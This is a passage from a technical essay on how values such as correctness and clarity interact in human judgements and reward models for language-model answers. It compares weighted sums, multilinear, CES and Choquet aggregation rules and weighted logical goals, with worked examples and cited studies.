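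Checking requirements in a fixed order doesn't by itself show an interaction. If the traveller has three yes-or-no requirements, an additive utility with weights of 4, 2 and 1 reproduces all her choices between two hotels, even if she never adds anything up, because meeting the first requirement outweighs meeting both of the others. But there is an interaction if she considers every hotel that fails a requirement equally useless. Being near the beach then improves a three-star hotel but not a two-star one, so the interaction is positive on any scale.

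Other choices don't fit any utility function. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, showed that under special conditions people predictably prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. In his series of gambles, the chance of winning rose in small steps from 7/24 to 11/24 while the prize fell from $5 to $4. Some participants chose the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, because the chances looked nearly the same, but the better chance when comparing gambles at opposite ends of the series. Adding interactions to a utility function wouldn't help to represent these choices, because the function would still rank the gambles in a single order from best to worst. However, Tversky had selected participants who showed this tendency in a preliminary session.

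Brandstätter (2006) describes heuristics that put attributes in order of priority and never sum them. The evidence for one of these, the priority heuristic for gambles, is disputed. Birnbaum (2008) notes in *New tests of cumulative prospect theory and the priority heuristic* that earlier experiments had contradicted this heuristic. Critics replied that features of those experiments might have triggered other heuristics, so he designed new tests without those features.

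People may also use several rules in one decision. In think-aloud studies by psychologists in the 1970s, participants often used cutoffs to discard most of the options, then weighed the advantages and disadvantages of the rest. A person comparing two answers from a language model may therefore be more willing to trade one quality for another than someone searching through twenty.

Some trade-offs offend people, such as weighing a child's life against money. Philip Tetlock calls these "taboo" trade-offs. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), he and his colleagues asked participants to judge a hospital administrator who had to choose between paying for an operation to save a child and spending the money on other hospital needs. Participants thought worse of him if he deliberated for a long time, even if he eventually saved the child. When he had to choose between the lives of two children,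 long deliberation made them think better of him.

It isn't obvious what a refusal to trade life for money implies about the utility function. The refusal could reflect a very large weight on life in an additive function, a fixed priority of life over money, or a separate value, such as not being the sort of person who would consider the trade. None of these requires life and money to be complements or substitutes.

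### Varying two attributes together

The most direct way to look for interactions is a conjoint study, in which people rate or choose between descriptions of products whose attributes vary in combination. The researcher has to choose the combinations carefully. Suppose a study tests the correctness, clarity and brevity of answers but, to save effort, shows only four of the eight possible combinations. In these four, an answer is brief exactly when it is both correct and clear, or neither. The researcher then can't separate the effect of brevity from the interaction between correctness and clarity.

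According to a rule of thumb in Louviere, Hensher and Swait's textbook *Stated Choice Methods* (2000), the separate effects of the attributes typically account for 70–90% of the explained variance in such studies, and interactions between pairs for 5–15%. An interaction with a share this small can still be important. In the example above, its share was 11%, and it made clarity four times as valuable in a correct answer as in an incorrect one.

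The interactions people show can also depend on what else they are rating. The expected payoff of a gamble is the chance of winning multiplied by the prize, so the two should be strong complements, because a higher chance of winning is worth nothing if the prize is zero. Yet Mellers, Chang and Birnbaum propose that under some conditions people rate the attractiveness of gambles by adding a term for the chance and a term for the prize. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) found that including certain extra gambles changed how people ranked the others, in a way that suggested more people were multiplying the two. They explain this by proposing that people kept the same values but changed the rule for combining them. If annotators of language-model answers behave similarly, the measured interaction between correctness and clarity could depend on which other answers they saw.

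Rating scales can create interactions too. Suppose a reader gives a score of 1 to an answer with neither of two attributes, and each attribute adds 3 points for her. An answer with only one gets 4, and an answer with both should get 7. If the scale stops at 5, the answer with both gets 5 instead, and the interaction appears to be 5 − 4 − 4 + 1 = −2. The attributes then look like substitutes, even though their values to her are additive.

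### Reasons to expect interactions

Some arguments for interactions do not rely on fitting models to judgements. The philosopher G. E. Moore argued in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values of its parts. He called such wholes organic unities. For example, he thought that a beautiful object has little value if nobody is aware of it, and that mere awareness has little value, but that awareness of a beautiful object can be very valuable. In the terms used here, beauty and awareness are complements.

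Moore held that each part in these cases keeps its own value and that the whole has some extra value, while Jonathan Dancy, in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), argues that a part's value can change with its context. This disagreement doesn't affect the interaction, which depends only on the values of the four combinations. An additive theorist could instead count "appreciating beauty" as a separate attribute with its own value. This always works, but only because it adds the interaction to the list of attributes.

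A less controversial source of interactions is that people value many things for what they lead to. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) calculates the value of an outcome as its intrinsic value plus the difference it makes to the chances of other outcomes, weighted by their value. A flu vaccine is worth a lot to someone who catches flu easily and almost nothing to someone who is already immune. Suppose catching flu has a value of −10, and a person has a 30% chance of catching it if she is neither vaccinated nor immune, and no chance otherwise. Having neither protection is worth −3, while having one or both is worth 0. The interaction is therefore −3, which makes vaccination and immunity substitutes.

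The same reasoning applies to answers. Suppose readers understand 90% of clear answers and 40% of unclear ones, and that understanding a correct answer is worth 10, while understanding an incorrect one misleads them and is worth −5. Clarity then adds 5 to the value of a correct answer and subtracts 2.5 from that of an incorrect one, so the interaction is +7.5. The numbers are invented, but clarity is useful because it helps readers absorb what an answer says, so its value must depend on whether the answer is true. This seems a stronger reason to expect the interaction than any of the judgement experiments.

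### Values without a common scale

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that some values are incommensurable, meaning that there is no common scale for comparing them. Modelling interactions between values can't solve this problem. The paper's example is a choice between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to one that offers material security but no political freedom. A person might prefer neither option without considering them equally good. We could test whether she is indifferent by adding a small sum of money to one option. If she were, she should then prefer that option, but she may not.

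Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a preferential gap and cite experimental evidence that people have such gaps. A single utility function can't represent one, with or without interactions, because it gives each option one number, so either one option ranks higher or the two are tied. If people had to choose anyway and split evenly, the Bradley-Terry model would treat the options as equally good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest alternatives, including giving each option several numbers or a range of possible utilities. They also propose modelling decisions in three stages, in which a person evaluates the options by each value separately, compares the values where she can, and then decides.

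De Font-Reaulx defends something closer to a common scale, citing neuroscience research that explains motivation as calculation in a basic currency of subjective value. But a person's brain could use such a currency to reach a decision without the person having a settled view about which option was better. A more practical reply is that a language model has to give some answer, so it needs a way to choose even where people's preferences have gaps. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves accept that utility functions can be useful approximations, and that learning a reward suits narrow tasks where people are willing to trade off their values. Comparing two explanations for correctness and clarity is plausibly such a task, but choosing between political freedom and security is not.

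### What ratings of language-model answers show

The most relevant data come from people who rate answers on several attributes and also say which answer they prefer overall. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia et al., 2026) analyses such ratings from MultiPref, where four evaluators compare each pair of answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. When an evaluator considered one answer better on at least one of these attributes and worse on none, she preferred it overall in all but 23 (0.7%) of 3,269 held-out comparisons. But this preference follows from any utility that increases with each attribute, so these comparisons provide no evidence about interactions.

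The informative comparisons are conflicts, where each answer is better than the other in some respect. For each of 80 evaluators, Pan and colleagues took up to four of the earliest conflicts and looked for positive weights that would reproduce that evaluator's overall preferences. They found such weights for 78 of the 80.

This is only weak support for additivity, because the test was very easy to pass. Fourteen of the 78 had expressed no overall preference in any conflict, so there was nothing to fit. An evaluator with only one preference can't fail either, because we can put nearly all the weight on an attribute that favours the chosen answer. The number of conflicts available implies that at most 50 of the 80 evaluators had two or more preferences, and the two failures must come from this group.

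Even several conflicts between values may not be enough to show whether an evaluator's judgements involve interactions. Suppose an evaluator sees three conflicts, all with equal margins: helpfulness against truthfulness, truthfulness against harmlessness, and helpfulness against harmlessness. Additive weights fit six of the eight possible sets of preferences, failing only when the preferences are circular. If someone chose by tossing a coin, additive weights would still fit their choices 75% of the time.

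When Pan and colleagues allowed one, two, four and eight conflicts per evaluator, the number of evaluators they couldn't fit rose from 0 to 1, 2 and 4. Longer records would probably have produced more failures, though these wouldn't necessarily be due to interactions. An evaluator might be inconsistent, or might care about something other than the three attributes. The ordinal test of additivity described earlier could distinguish between some of these explanations, but it requires knowing how good each answer is on each attribute. MultiPref's ratings record only which answer is better, and roughly by how much.

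The held-out data provide a better test. The fitted weights settled 110 comparisons that the simpler rule had left open. The evaluator had an overall preference in 106 of these, and the weights got 16 wrong (15%). The error rate for all comparisons was much lower, at 1.2% (39 of 3,375), but only because most involved no conflict. Additive weights are clearly better than chance, but we can't tell how much of the remaining error a model with interactions would remove, because Pan and colleagues didn't fit one.

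They also analysed HUMAINE, a larger dataset with four criteria: task performance, communication style, fluidity of interaction, and trust, ethics and safety. In 723 comparisons with an overall preference, three criteria favoured one side and the fourth favoured the other. People sided with the three 96% of the time, as an equally weighted sum would predict. The reported totals also allow a rough test of whether safety acts as a veto. People still sided with the majority in 211 of 225 cases (94%) when safety alone favoured the other side, and in 484 of 498 (97%) when one of the other criteria did. Safety therefore rarely overrode the other three criteria, but the data record only which side was safer, so they could easily miss a veto on serious failures. People's overall impressions might also have influenced how they rated each criterion, which would make almost any sensible rule look accurate.

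Disagreement about the attributes is a much larger source of error. For 2,707 MultiPref comparisons, Pan and colleagues replaced each evaluator's own attribute ratings with the average of the other three evaluators' ratings. The error rate of the simple rule rose from 0.6% to 28.8%. Given Dawes's point about measurement error, a study that predicts one person's preferences from another person's attribute ratings will tend to make those preferences look additive, whether or not they are.

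Language models are not a safe substitute for human evaluators here. Pan and colleagues gave six models the exact results of comparisons on five yes-or-no criteria, with step-by-step reasoning switched off where possible. They told the models not to pick a winner when the criteria conflicted, and not to count which answer won more of them. The models still picked a winner in 9–81% of 1,345 conflicts. In all 577 cases where a model chose the same answer after the order was reversed, that answer had won more criteria. Equal weights would produce this pattern, so labels from such judges could look additive even if people's values interact.

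## Which formulas express interactions between graded values?

Aggregation rules are formulas that turn scores on several attributes into one reward. The multilinear form, the constant-elasticity family and the Choquet integral can all make the worth of one attribute depend on the level of another, unlike a weighted sum. Two rules can give the same rewards to perfect and worthless answers but very different rewards to mediocre ones, so the choice of formula matters as well as its parameters.

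### The weighted sum

If an answer has scores x₁, …, xₙ on n attributes, its weighted sum is w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. The weights set the fixed rate at which a gain on one attribute makes up for a loss on another, and every interaction is zero.

A weighted sum also cannot select some compromises. Suppose a model can give three answers to a prompt, with scores for correctness and clarity of (9,1), (1,9) and (4,4). If the weights are w and 1 − w, the two unbalanced answers score 1 + 8w and 9 − 8w. These add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or more. The balanced answer always scores 4, so it cannot win with any weights. *RIGA* (Benabbou, Leroy and Lust, 2023), a paper on searching for good compromises, gives an example with more options. Several are Pareto optimal, meaning that no other option is at least as good on every criterion and better on one, but a weighted sum can select only two of them.

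An additive utility can favor balance without any interaction between attributes if each attribute has diminishing returns. For example, (9,1) and (4,4) tie if the utility sums the attributes' square roots, because 3 + 1 = 2 + 2, and (4,4) wins if it sums their logarithms.

### The multilinear form

In the 1970s, the decision theorists Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out a formula that adds a product term for each group of attributes. For correctness and clarity it is

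u = k₁c + k₂l + k₁₂cl,

where c and l are the person's utilities for correctness and clarity taken alone. Each runs from 0 at the worst level to 1 at the best. If u also runs from 0 to 1, the constants sum to 1, so k₁₂ = 1 − k₁ − k₂. The earlier utility 2c + l + 3cl has this form, and dividing it by 6 gives constants of 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2.

*Defining Utility as a Measure of Preference Under Uncertainty* (2025) applies the formula to cancer drug trials, with efficacy and toxicity as the attributes. The interaction is positive when the individual constants for the two attributes sum to less than 1. Reducing toxicity then raises the utility of an effective drug more than that of an ineffective one.

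We can read the constants as the probabilities at which a person is indifferent between a sure answer and a gamble. For k₁, the sure answer is fully correct but has the worst clarity. The gamble gives an answer that is perfect in both respects with probability p, and otherwise one that is worst in both. The sure answer has a utility of k₁ and the gamble has an expected utility of p, so the person is indifferent when p = k₁. With the values above, this probability is 1/3 for correctness and 1/6 for clarity.

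With three attributes, the formula has three single terms, three pair terms and a term for the product of all three, which lets one attribute change how the other two interact. The interaction between attributes 1 and 2, for example, is k₁₂ + k₁₂₃u₃. Lehmann's shoe example requires such a term, since a left and a right shoe stop being complements once the person has a spare left shoe.

Ha and Haddawy (2013), in *Problem-Focused Incremental Elicitation of Multi-Attribute Utility Models*, state the theorem that justifies the formula. It applies if each attribute is utility independent of the rest, meaning that a person's preferences among gambles on that attribute do not depend on the fixed levels of the others. For example, if she prefers moderate clarity for certain to an even chance of excellent or poor clarity, she must prefer it whether the answers are correct or incorrect. *Graphical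 Models for Preference and Utility* (2013) describes such judgements as fairly natural and common. An additive utility requires much more, because she must also be indifferent to whether correctness and clarity occur in the same answers, as in the earlier choice between two language models.

Utility independence fails for the expert reader who likes extra clarity in incorrect answers but finds it tedious in correct ones. The multilinear formula can still reproduce her values. In 2c + l − 2cl, clarity (l) adds 1 to an incorrect answer (c = 0) and subtracts 1 from a correct one (c = 1). As *A Hybrid Approach to Reasoning with Partially Elicited Preference Models* (2013) points out, utility independence implies the multilinear form, but the converse holds only if the constants also satisfy a set of inequalities. A developer who leaves these out could end up with a reward that falls as answers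 improve.

The formula also keeps the interaction equally strong along the whole scale, as the earlier product formula did. If each point of correctness has the same value by itself, the formula can't represent a case where clarity is worthless until correctness reaches 8 out of 10 and valuable above that.

Its main drawback is size. There is a constant for every group of attributes, which makes 2ⁿ − 1 in total, or 1,023 for ten attributes. Keeney and Raiffa's theory offers a shorter version if every group of attributes, and not only each single one, is utility independent of the rest. The utility is then either additive or multiplicative:

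1 + ku = (1 + kk₁u₁)(1 + kk₂u₂) … (1 + kkₙuₙ).

A multiplicative utility needs only one constant for each attribute, because those constants determine k. But k fixes the sign of every pairwise interaction, so the pairs must be all complements or all substitutes. It therefore cannot treat correctness and clarity as complements while treating two worked examples as substitutes.

When a utility has product terms, average scores on each attribute can also be misleading, because a model with higher averages can have lower average utility. In an example adapted from Ha and Haddawy, two language models are scored on correctness and clarity, and an answer's utility is the product of the two scores. Half of the first model's answers score (1,0) and half score (0,1). A quarter of the second model's answers score (1,0), a quarter score (0,1), and half score (⅓,⅓). The first model has the higher average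 on both attributes, 1/2 against 5/12, but its average utility is 0, while the second model's is 1/18. Ha and Haddawy prove that this reversal can't happen if the utility is additive, or if the attributes vary independently in each model's answers.

### The constant-elasticity family

The constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) formula raises each score to a power ρ, takes a weighted average and then reverses the power:

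u = (w₁x₁^ρ + … + wₙxₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where the weights sum to 1. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ), and a higher elasticity means easier compensation. Du (2018), in *Ranking via Arrow-Debreu Equilibrium*, lists three well-known special cases. At ρ = 1 the formula is a weighted sum. As ρ approaches 0 it becomes the Cobb-Douglas form, which multiplies the scores together after raising each to the power of its weight. As ρ falls towards minus infinity it becomes the Leontief form, which in this version is simply the lowest score.

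The table compares the answers (9,1) and (4,4) under formulas from this family, with correctness and clarity weighted equally. The last column gives the clarity score that an answer starting at (4,4) would need to make up for a fall in correctness from 4 to 2.

| ρ | Elasticity | Score of (9,1) | Score of (4,4) | Clarity needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (weighted sum) | infinite | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| ½ | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6.7 |
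| near 0 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| −1 | ½ | 1.8 | 4 | no score is high enough |
| minus infinity (minimum) | 0 | 1 | 4 | no score is high enough |

When ρ = ½, the formula averages the square roots of 9 and 1, which are 3 and 1, to get 2. Squaring that gives 4, so the two answers tie. When ρ is below ½, the balanced answer scores higher.

The parameter ρ therefore governs compensation, but its sign can be misleading. *A Consumer-Theoretic Characterization of Fisher Market Equilibria* (2021) follows a common, demand-based convention in calling goods gross substitutes when ρ is between 0 and 1, and complements when it is negative. For two attributes x and y, the cross-derivative is (1 − ρ)uₓuᵧ/u, where uₓ and uᵧ are their marginal utilities. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, gives the same expression for goods that firms combine in production.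 The cross-derivative is positive whenever ρ is below 1, so attributes are complements in the strict sense even in most of the range where economists call them gross substitutes.

A CES formula reproduces the running example's values of 0, 2, 1 and 6, with their interaction of +3, when ρ is about 0.49 and we multiply the result by 6. A developer who had read that complements require a negative ρ would choose a formula in which a score of zero on either attribute makes the whole answer worth zero. A correct but completely unclear answer would then be worth 0 instead of 2.

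Substitutes in the strict sense need ρ above 1, which Du and many other economists exclude. The two worked examples, worth 0, 2, 2 and 3, correspond to ρ of about 1.71 if we multiply the formula by 3. A formula with ρ above 1 also rewards imbalance. At ρ = 2, an answer that scores 9 on one value and 1 on the other is worth 6.4, more than an answer that scores 6 on both.

We can get substitutes without rewarding imbalance by taking a concave function of the whole score. The square root of a weighted sum ranks answers in the same order as the sum, but its interactions are negative. In general, if we raise a CES score to a positive power s, the attributes are complements when ρ is less than s and substitutes when ρ is greater than s. The rate of compensation depends on ρ and the weights but not on s.

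A plain CES formula uses the same ρ for every pair of attributes. Economists who need different elasticities nest one formula inside another, which *Switching Economics for Physics and the Carbon Price Inflation* (2016) describes as the usual practice in computer models of whole economies. To score an answer, we could combine the two worked examples into a single illustration score with ρ = 1.71, and then combine that score with correctness using ρ = −1. But an attribute outside a nest must have the same elasticity with everything inside it, a restriction that *Productivity propagation with networks transformation* (2019) derives for a chain of nested formulas. Correctness would therefore have the same elasticity with both examples, even if one of them only made sense in a correct answer.

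CES scores also depend on where zero is. If a grader adds 1 to every score, the tie at ρ = ½ becomes a win for the unbalanced answer, by 5.2 to 5. Lampariello, Sagratella and colleagues (2024), in *Scalarization via utility functions in multi-objective optimization*, deal with this by choosing a reference level for each objective and applying the formula to the improvement over it. A problem is convex if, for any two achievable outcomes, their average or something better is also achievable. They prove that in convex problems every Pareto optimal outcome maximises a formula of this kind with suitable parameters, but a weighted sum can also reach every such outcome. The choice between (9,1), (1,9) and (4,4) isn't convex, and the minimum selects the balanced answer there, which no weighted sum can do.

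### The Choquet integral

The Choquet integral gives a weight to every group of attributes, and these weights together form a capacity. The weight of a group is the value of an answer with full marks on that group and zero on everything else. The empty group has weight 0, and the group of all attributes has weight 1. Adding an attribute to a group never lowers its weight.

Suppose correctness alone has a weight of 0.2, clarity alone has 0.2, and the two together have 1. We find the value of (9,1) as follows:

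1. Sort the scores from lowest to highest, which puts clarity at 1 and correctness at 9.
2. Both attributes reach a score of 1, so multiply the first point by their joint weight: 1 × 1 = 1.
3. Only correctness reaches the remaining 8 points, so multiply them by its single weight: 8 × 0.2 = 1.6.
4. Add the results to get 2.6.

The answer (4,4) is worth 4, because both attributes reach all four points. If each attribute alone has a weight of 0.8 instead of 0.2, (9,1) is worth 1 + 8 × 0.8 = 7.4, while (4,4) is still worth 4. The interaction is 1 − 0.2 − 0.2 = +0.6 with weights of 0.2 and 1 − 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.6 with weights of 0.8. The integral can therefore express both complements and substitutes, unlike the usual CES family.

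The integral is a weighted sum whose weights depend on the order of the scores. With single weights of 0.2, each point on the lower score adds 0.8 to the total and each point on the higher score adds 0.2. The value of extra clarity changes only when clarity overtakes correctness, so the interaction is zero if, for example, correctness rises from 8 to 9 while clarity rises from 1 to 2. The integral can therefore only approximate the preferences of a reader who cares a little more about clarity with each extra point of correctness.

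Benabbou and colleagues give an example with three criteria. The single weights are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3. Criteria 1 and 2 together have a weight of 0.4, criteria 1 and 3 have 0.7, and criteria 2 and 3 have 0.6. An option with values of 3, 2 and 5 gets 2 × 1 for the part that all three reach, 1 × 0.7 for the next point, which only criteria 1 and 3 reach, and 2 × 0.3 for the last two, which makes 3.3. (Their values are costs, so lower is better, but the arithmetic is the same.)

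In this capacity, the interaction between criteria 1 and 3 is 0.7 − 0.2 − 0.3 = +0.2 if criterion 2 is absent and 1 − 0.4 − 0.6 + 0.1 = +0.1 if it is present. Grabisch, Labreuche and Vansnick (2008), in *On the Extension of Pseudo-Boolean Functions for the Aggregation of Interacting Criteria*, define the interaction index as a weighted average of a pair's interaction over every possible set of other criteria. With three criteria the weights are equal, so the index here is +0.15. An index of zero could mean that two criteria never interact or that they are complements in some answers and substitutes in others.

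### One capacity, two formulas

Grabisch and colleagues also show how closely the Choquet integral is related to the multilinear form. Both can start from the same capacity and use the same coefficients. The multilinear form multiplies each coefficient by the product of the scores in the group, and the Choquet integral multiplies it by their minimum. For single weights of 0.2, the two formulas are

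0.2x + 0.2y + 0.6xy and 0.2x + 0.2y + 0.6 min(x, y).

They are identical when every score is 0 or 1. Here is what happens in between, with the earlier answers rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

| Formula | Single weights | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.4, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilinear | 0.2 | 0.254 | 0.256 |
| Choquet | 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Multilinear | 0.8 | 0.746 | 0.544 |
| Choquet | 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.40 |

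With single weights of 0.2, the multilinear form gives the two answers almost equal scores, while the Choquet integral strongly favours the balanced one. To tell which formula is right for someone, we would have to ask how she values mediocre answers as well as extreme ones.

The formulas behave differently outside this range too. If every score is the same, the Choquet integral returns that score, but the multilinear form generally doesn't. Grabisch and colleagues calculate that, when each value alone has a weight of 0.9, the multilinear form gives 1 if both scores are 1 and −1.8 if both are 3. They therefore recommend using it only for scores between 0 and 1.

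### Keeping only the pairs

A full Choquet integral needs as many weights as the multilinear form. The usual remedy is a 2-additive capacity, which keeps the coefficients for single attributes and pairs and sets the rest to zero. The value of an answer is then a weighted sum of its scores plus, for each pair, a coefficient times the lower of the two scores. Ten attributes require 55 coefficients (10 for single attributes and 45 for pairs), compared with 10 for a weighted sum and 1,023 for the full integral. *Deck of Cards method for Hierarchical, Robust and Stochastic Ordinal Regression* (2024) calls this a useful compromise between a weighted sum, which is too simple, and the full integral, whose weights are hard to obtain from people.

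Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel (2026), in *CHOQOLATE*, use 2-additive integrals as layers in an image classifier and write them in a more readable form. A term in min(x, y) expresses complements because it is large only when both scores are high, while a term in max(x, y) expresses substitutes because it is large when either score is high. The minimum and maximum of two scores add up to the sum of the scores, so 0.8x + 0.8y − 0.6 min(x, y) equals 0.2x + 0.2y + 0.6 max(x, y), where all the coefficients are positive and sum to 1.

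This notation also separates importance from interaction. An attribute's Shapley value, which measures its overall contribution, is its own coefficient plus half the coefficients of the pairs that include it. Correctness and clarity each have a Shapley value of 0.5 in both capacities above. A developer who looked only at these values could not tell the two rewards apart, although one ranks (4,4) above (9,1) and the other does the reverse.

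A 2-additive capacity has coefficients only for single attributes and pairs, so it cannot express some requirements that involve three attributes. Suppose an answer is worthless unless it is correct, clear and safe. Every single attribute and every pair then has a weight of 0, so all the coefficients are 0, and an answer with all three attributes is also worth 0. This requirement needs a coefficient for the group of three. The same problem arises with yes-or-no goals.

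### The need for a common scale

The Choquet integral sorts the scores, so an answer's correctness score must be comparable with its clarity score. Shifting one of the scales can reverse a ranking. For example, if correctness and clarity each have a single weight of 0.2, two answers with scores of (6,5) and (4,7) get 5.2 and 4.6, so the first wins. If a stricter grader takes 3 points off every clarity score, the answers become (6,2) and (4,4) and get 2.8 and 4, so the second wins. An equally weighted sum ties them under both graders, because the stricter one lowers both totals by the same amount.

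If we change the unit or zero of one attribute's scale, we can keep the multilinear form's ranking the same by adjusting its constants. In CES, new weights can compensate for a change of unit but not for a change of zero. With the Choquet integral, the ranking is guaranteed to stay the same only if we change every attribute's scale in the same way.

Analysts usually create a common scale by fixing two points on each attribute. In *The Choquet integral for the aggregation of interval scales* (2008), 0 is a level the person finds completely unacceptable and 1 is a level she finds perfectly satisfactory. Kazmierczak and colleagues instead use the lowest and highest scores in the training data. That is convenient but would be risky for a reward model, because if every training answer scored between 7 and 9 for correctness, a 7 would count as a complete failure.

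Grabisch and colleagues put zero at a neutral level instead, so scores can be negative, and the integral can then be extended in two ways. Suppose an answer scores 2 for correctness and −4 for harmlessness, and each criterion alone has a weight of 0.2. The ordinary Choquet integral gives −4 + 6 × 0.2 = −2.8, because the worst score gets most of the weight. The Šipoš integral handles gains and losses separately and gives 0.2 × 2 − 0.2 × 4 = −0.4. Grabisch and colleagues prefer the Šipoš integral because it is the only one of their candidates that meets all their conditions for measuring attractiveness. But in a reward model, −0.4 may be too small a penalty for a harmful answer.

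It may be possible to learn the common scale from choices instead of assuming it. Timonin (2016), in *Conjoint axiomatization of the Choquet integral for heterogeneous product sets*, doesn't assume that attributes are comparable and shows that a Choquet representation of someone's preferences itself implies an order between their levels. This order seems to come from the kink in the formula. A person's rate of exchange between clarity and correctness changes where one score overtakes the other, and that point shows which level of clarity matches which level of correctness. If the two attributes don't interact, there is no such point, but then a weighted sum is enough and the levels don't need to be matched.

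## How briefly can a list of weighted goals express interactions?

The length of the list depends on which logical connectives the goals may use. Suppose a reader wants at least one of ten possible worked examples and doesn't care about any more. One goal is enough if goals may contain "or", but 1,023 are needed if they may only contain "and". If she wants all ten examples, these numbers are reversed. Allowing both words keeps the list short in either case, but the weights no longer show directly which attributes are complements.

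### Utility as a sum of weights

Consider attributes that an answer either has or lacks. A goal is a formula of propositional logic, which combines attributes with "and", "or" and "not", and each goal has a weight. The utility of an outcome is the sum of the weights of the goals it meets. Uckelman, Chevaleyre and colleagues (2009), in *Representing Utility Functions via Weighted Goals*, analyse a whole family of these languages, which differ in the formulas and weights they allow. (A rubric that gives points for separate criteria is a simple case, with one attribute in each goal.)

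The earlier values for correctness and clarity were 0 for neither, 2 for correctness alone, 1 for clarity alone and 6 for both. Three goals reproduce them:

- correct: 2
- clear: 1
- correct and clear: 3

An answer was worth 0 with neither worked example, 2 with either one alone and 3 with both. To express this, we could give each example a weight of 2 and the goal "first and second" a weight of −1. Or we could give each example and the goal "first or second" a weight of 1. An answer with one example then meets two goals and gets 2, and an answer with both meets all three and gets 3.

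Uckelman and colleagues give an example with three attributes. The goal of having at least one attribute has a weight of 2, the goal of having both attributes in a pair has a weight of 1 for each of the three pairs, and the goal of having all three has a weight of −2. An outcome with one attribute is worth 2, and an outcome with two is worth 2 + 1 = 3. An outcome with all three is worth 2 + 3 − 2 = 3, so adding the third attribute to any two adds no value.

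### One list of conjunctions for every utility function

A conjunction is a goal that joins attributes with "and". Chevaleyre, Endriss and Lang (2006), in *Expressive Power of Weighted Propositional Formulas for Cardinal Preference Modelling*, show that weighted conjunctions without "not" can express every utility function over yes-or-no attributes. These include the empty conjunction, which every outcome meets, so its weight adds the same amount to every outcome's utility.

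There is also only one way to choose the weights. An outcome with no attributes meets only the empty conjunction, so that weight must equal the outcome's utility. An outcome with just one attribute meets one further goal, whose weight must be the difference between the two outcomes' utilities. For an outcome with two attributes, we already know every weight except that of the pair. If we continue in order of the number of attributes, each outcome has exactly one unknown weight.

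The resulting formula is the Möbius inversion. If u(Y) is the utility of an outcome with exactly the attributes in Y, the weight of the conjunction of all the attributes in X is

w(X) = Σ (−1)^(|X| − |Y|) u(Y),

where the sum runs over every group Y contained in X, including X itself and the empty group. The weight of a pair is its interaction when no other attribute is present.

Larger conjunctions describe how other attributes change that interaction. In Lehmann's shoe example, suppose there are two left shoes and one right shoe, and a collection is worth the number of complete pairs in it. The Möbius inversion gives a weight of 1 to each pair of a left shoe and the right shoe, −1 to all three shoes together, and 0 to everything else. The interaction between two attributes in a given setting is the sum of the weights of all conjunctions that contain both attributes and whose other attributes,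 if any, are already present. For the first left shoe and the right shoe, this sum is 1 if the second left shoe is absent and 1 − 1 = 0 if it is present.

The multilinear form and the Choquet integral use these weights as coefficients for graded scores. A utility is k-additive if every conjunction with a nonzero weight has at most k attributes, so an additive utility is 1-additive. With ten attributes, a 2-additive utility has 55 weights, not counting the constant. Allowing interactions among three attributes raises the number to 175.

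Allowing "or" and "not" in short goals doesn't let a list express more than "and" alone does. We can replace the goal "a or b" with "a", "b" and a negative weight on "a and b", and we can replace "a and not b" with "a" and a negative weight on "a and b". Neither replacement includes a goal longer than the original. Uckelman and colleagues use such replacements to prove that goals mentioning at most k attributes give exactly the k-additive functions, whichever connectives they contain. Expressing the earlier requirement for correctness, clarity and safety therefore takes a goal that mentions all three.

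### What each restriction excludes

The table gives the main results from the two papers. Goals contain "not" only where indicated, and the empty conjunction counts as a conjunction.

| Goals | Weights | Utility functions they can express |
|---|---|---|
| Single attributes | any | additive, with 0 for an outcome that has no attributes |
| Single attributes or their negations | any | all additive ones |
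| Conjunctions of at most k attributes | any | all k-additive ones |
| Conjunctions | any | all |
| Disjunctions (goals with "or") | any | all that give 0 to an outcome with no attributes |
| Conjunctions | positive | those with no negative Möbius weight |
| Disjunctions | positive | some submodular ones |
| Mixtures of "and" and "or" | positive | all that are never negative and never fall when an attribute is added |
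| Conjunctions with "not" | positive | all that are never negative |
| Disjunctions with "not" | positive | only some that are never negative |

Positive weights are natural if we think of goals as achievements that earn points. But when the goals are conjunctions, positive weights rule out all substitutes, because a pair of substitutes has a negative weight. They also rule out some utilities in which no pair interacts negatively. Suppose an answer is worth 1 with at most one of three attributes, 2 with two and 3 with all three. The constant is 1 and each pair has a weight of 1, which adds up to 4 for an answer with all three attributes, so the three together need a weight of −1. Positive weights can express only utilities with a stronger property, which Chateauneuf and colleagues call infinite supermodularity.

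Disjunctions with positive weights, by contrast, can express only substitutes and additive utilities, and they can't express all substitutes. For example, if any one of three worked examples is worth 1, any two are worth 2, and all three are still worth 2, the disjunction of all three needs a weight of −1.

Positively weighted disjunctions can't express a strict requirement for two attributes, even if they can include "not". Suppose an answer is worth 1 if it is both correct and clear, and 0 otherwise. Every disjunction is true of at least one of the answers worth 0. For example, "correct or clear" is true of an answer that is only correct, and "clear or not correct" is true of an answer that is neither. Any positive weight would give one of these answers a positive utility, so all the weights must be 0, but then the answer with both attributes is worth 0 too.

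Goals that mix "and" and "or" can express both complements and substitutes with positive weights, as long as gaining an attribute never lowers the total value. Chevaleyre and colleagues illustrate their method with two attributes worth 2 and 5 alone and 6 together. The method produces three goals: "first or second" with a weight of 2, "second" with 3, and "first and second" with 1. The attributes are substitutes, because 6 − 2 − 5 = −1, so a positive weight on "first and second" in such a list doesn't show that the attributes are complements.

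### The cost of "at least one of ten"

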